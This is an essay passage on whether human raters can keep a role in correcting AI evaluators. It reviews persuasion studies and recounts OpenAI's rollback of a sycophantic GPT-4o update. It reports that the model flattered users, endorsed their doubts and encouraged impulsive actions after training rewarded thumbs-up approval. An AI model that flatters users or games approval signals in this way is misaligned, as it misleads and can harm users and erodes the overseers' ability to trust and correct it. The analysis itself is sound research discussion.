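There is good evidence that AI can change people's views. Tomašev and colleagues cite an experiment by Jakesch and colleagues (2023) in which writing with the help of an opinionated language model shifted people's views on policy. They also cite Costello and colleagues (2024), who found that short conversations with an AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories by 20% on average, an effect that lasted at least two months. In a third study, by Salvi and colleagues, GPT-4 was more persuasive than human opponents 64.4% of the time when it had basic information about the person it addressed.

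These experiments measured opinions about politics and conspiracies, not how people rate AI outputs. The conspiracy study also shows that an AI can influence people's judgment without damaging it. Someone who gave up a false belief after talking to an AI would probably be a better fact-checker, even though their judgments had become more like the AI's.

A company could look for the problem by comparing raters who use chatbots heavily with raters who rarely do. But the two groups would also differ in age, occupation and other ways, so a difference in their labels would prove little. Qiu and colleagues suggest a better design, in which a browser extension alters chatbot outputs for randomly chosen people. A few months later, researchers could have people with and without the altered outputs label the same replies. If the two groups disagreed, chatbot use would be the likely cause. If they agreed,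 they might still share habits picked up before the experiment.

### The withdrawal of a GPT-4o update

So far, the case that the loss becomes permanent rests on a theorem about idealised agents, simulations that assume the loop, and some ambiguous usage data. There is more everyday evidence that ordinary practices can correct it. Companies often replace their evaluators, they can keep old labels and hire new raters, and they receive complaints from users.

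Frequently replacing the evaluator helps less if the new one learns from its predecessor's labels, as at the company with the confident assistant. But a fault that nobody caught before release can still be corrected afterward. In one well-documented case, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model.

OpenAI released the update over two days, April 24 and 25, 2025. According to its report *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI had trained it with several reward signals, including a new one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. The company believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

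Human approval contributed to GPT‑4o's sycophancy. People sometimes press thumbs-up because a reply agrees with them, and training rewarded the model for such replies. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction.

Before release, the model did well on OpenAI's standard evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers, who spend time talking with each new model, reported that its behaviour felt "slightly off". None of the tests OpenAI required before a release measured sycophancy, so the company had to choose between the experts' impressions and the positive results. It released the update and later called this the wrong decision.

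OpenAI corrected the problem quickly. After two days of monitoring use of the new version and feedback on it, the company concluded on Sunday, April 27, that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began a rollback to the previous version that took about 24 hours. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) describes widespread reports of excessive flattery, including support for delusions, and growing concern among AI experts and former executives.

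All four conditions for a correction held. The testers had noticed something before release, and users noticed it afterwards. OpenAI had a written reference for how its models should behave, the Model Spec. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune (2025) that it has an entire section on avoiding sycophancy. The company still had the old version of the model, and public criticism gave it a strong reason to bring that version back.

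However, the written reference hadn't prevented the release, because someone still had to compare the model's behaviour with it, and OpenAI overruled the people who came closest to doing so. OpenAI has since promised to add tests for sycophancy and to let concerns about behaviour block a release even when the measurements look good. If it keeps that promise, it can act on testers' concerns before a model reaches millions of users.

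This case is good evidence that a company can quickly reverse a sudden and obvious fault. Users could compare the new version with the one they had used a week earlier. If OpenAI had introduced the same amount of flattery over a dozen small updates, the fault might never have become obvious, and OpenAI would have had no recent version without it to restore.

The OpenAI case is weaker evidence about replacing human raters. OpenAI doesn't say whether people or AI models supplied its main reward signal, so we can't tell whether AI feedback made the fault better or worse. The case does show that human signals can conflict. Quick reactions to single replies favoured the flattering model, while testers who spent longer with it had doubts. A company that wants people to correct its evaluator has to decide which of these judgments to collect.

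### Authority over one's own preferences

Jain and colleagues, who ran the DeepMind experiments, give a more basic reason to expect that people will keep a role. They argue that people are "definitionally more accurate" than any AI about human preferences. If you prefer the shorter of two summaries, a model that predicts you will prefer the longer one is wrong, even if it is more accurate than you about facts such as when a treaty was signed.

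They add that human values keep evolving, so an AI is unlikely to work out what people want in completely new situations without asking them. Even a developer that trained its models only on AI labels would need people to train and test the AI raters, or to write the principles those raters apply.

If this is right, a company can always get some reference by asking people what they want, no matter how capable its evaluator becomes. But people have this authority only over their own preferences. A contractor who rates customer-service replies is usually estimating what customers would want, and can get that wrong just as an AI can.

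Preferences can also rest on mistakes. A customer may prefer a reply that promises 30 days to return a product because she doesn't know that the real limit is 14. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025), whose view Tomašev and colleagues summarise, argue that preferences only stand in for people's values, norms and reasons. On this view, a rater who picks the better of two answers is judging whether they meet certain standards in a particular context, and that judgement can be wrong. Some users did like the flattering GPT-4o, but that didn't settle whether OpenAI should give it to them.

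It is also unclear which preferences should count when a person's preferences change. Tomašev and colleagues cite the philosopher Richard Pettigrew, who argues that a rational choice should give some weight to the values of a person's past, present and future selves. A rater's label records only present values, so even a sincere label can conflict with what the same person wanted last year or will want next year.

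The hardest case is when using AI has shaped people's own preferences. Someone who has come to like confident replies after years of using chatbots is reporting a real preference when they rate those replies highly. If the AI evaluator also scores them highly, it agrees with the person, and an audit has no error to find. Whether anything has gone wrong depends on whether the person would keep the preference after learning its origin and its drawbacks.

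A company could partly test whether raters' preference for confident replies is a mistake by showing them how often such replies turned out to be false, then asking them to judge the same pairs again. If many of them changed their minds, their earlier labels reflected a mistake, and so did the evaluator's agreement with those labels. If they didn't, the company would have little basis for overruling them, even if it suspected that they had acquired the preference by using its products.
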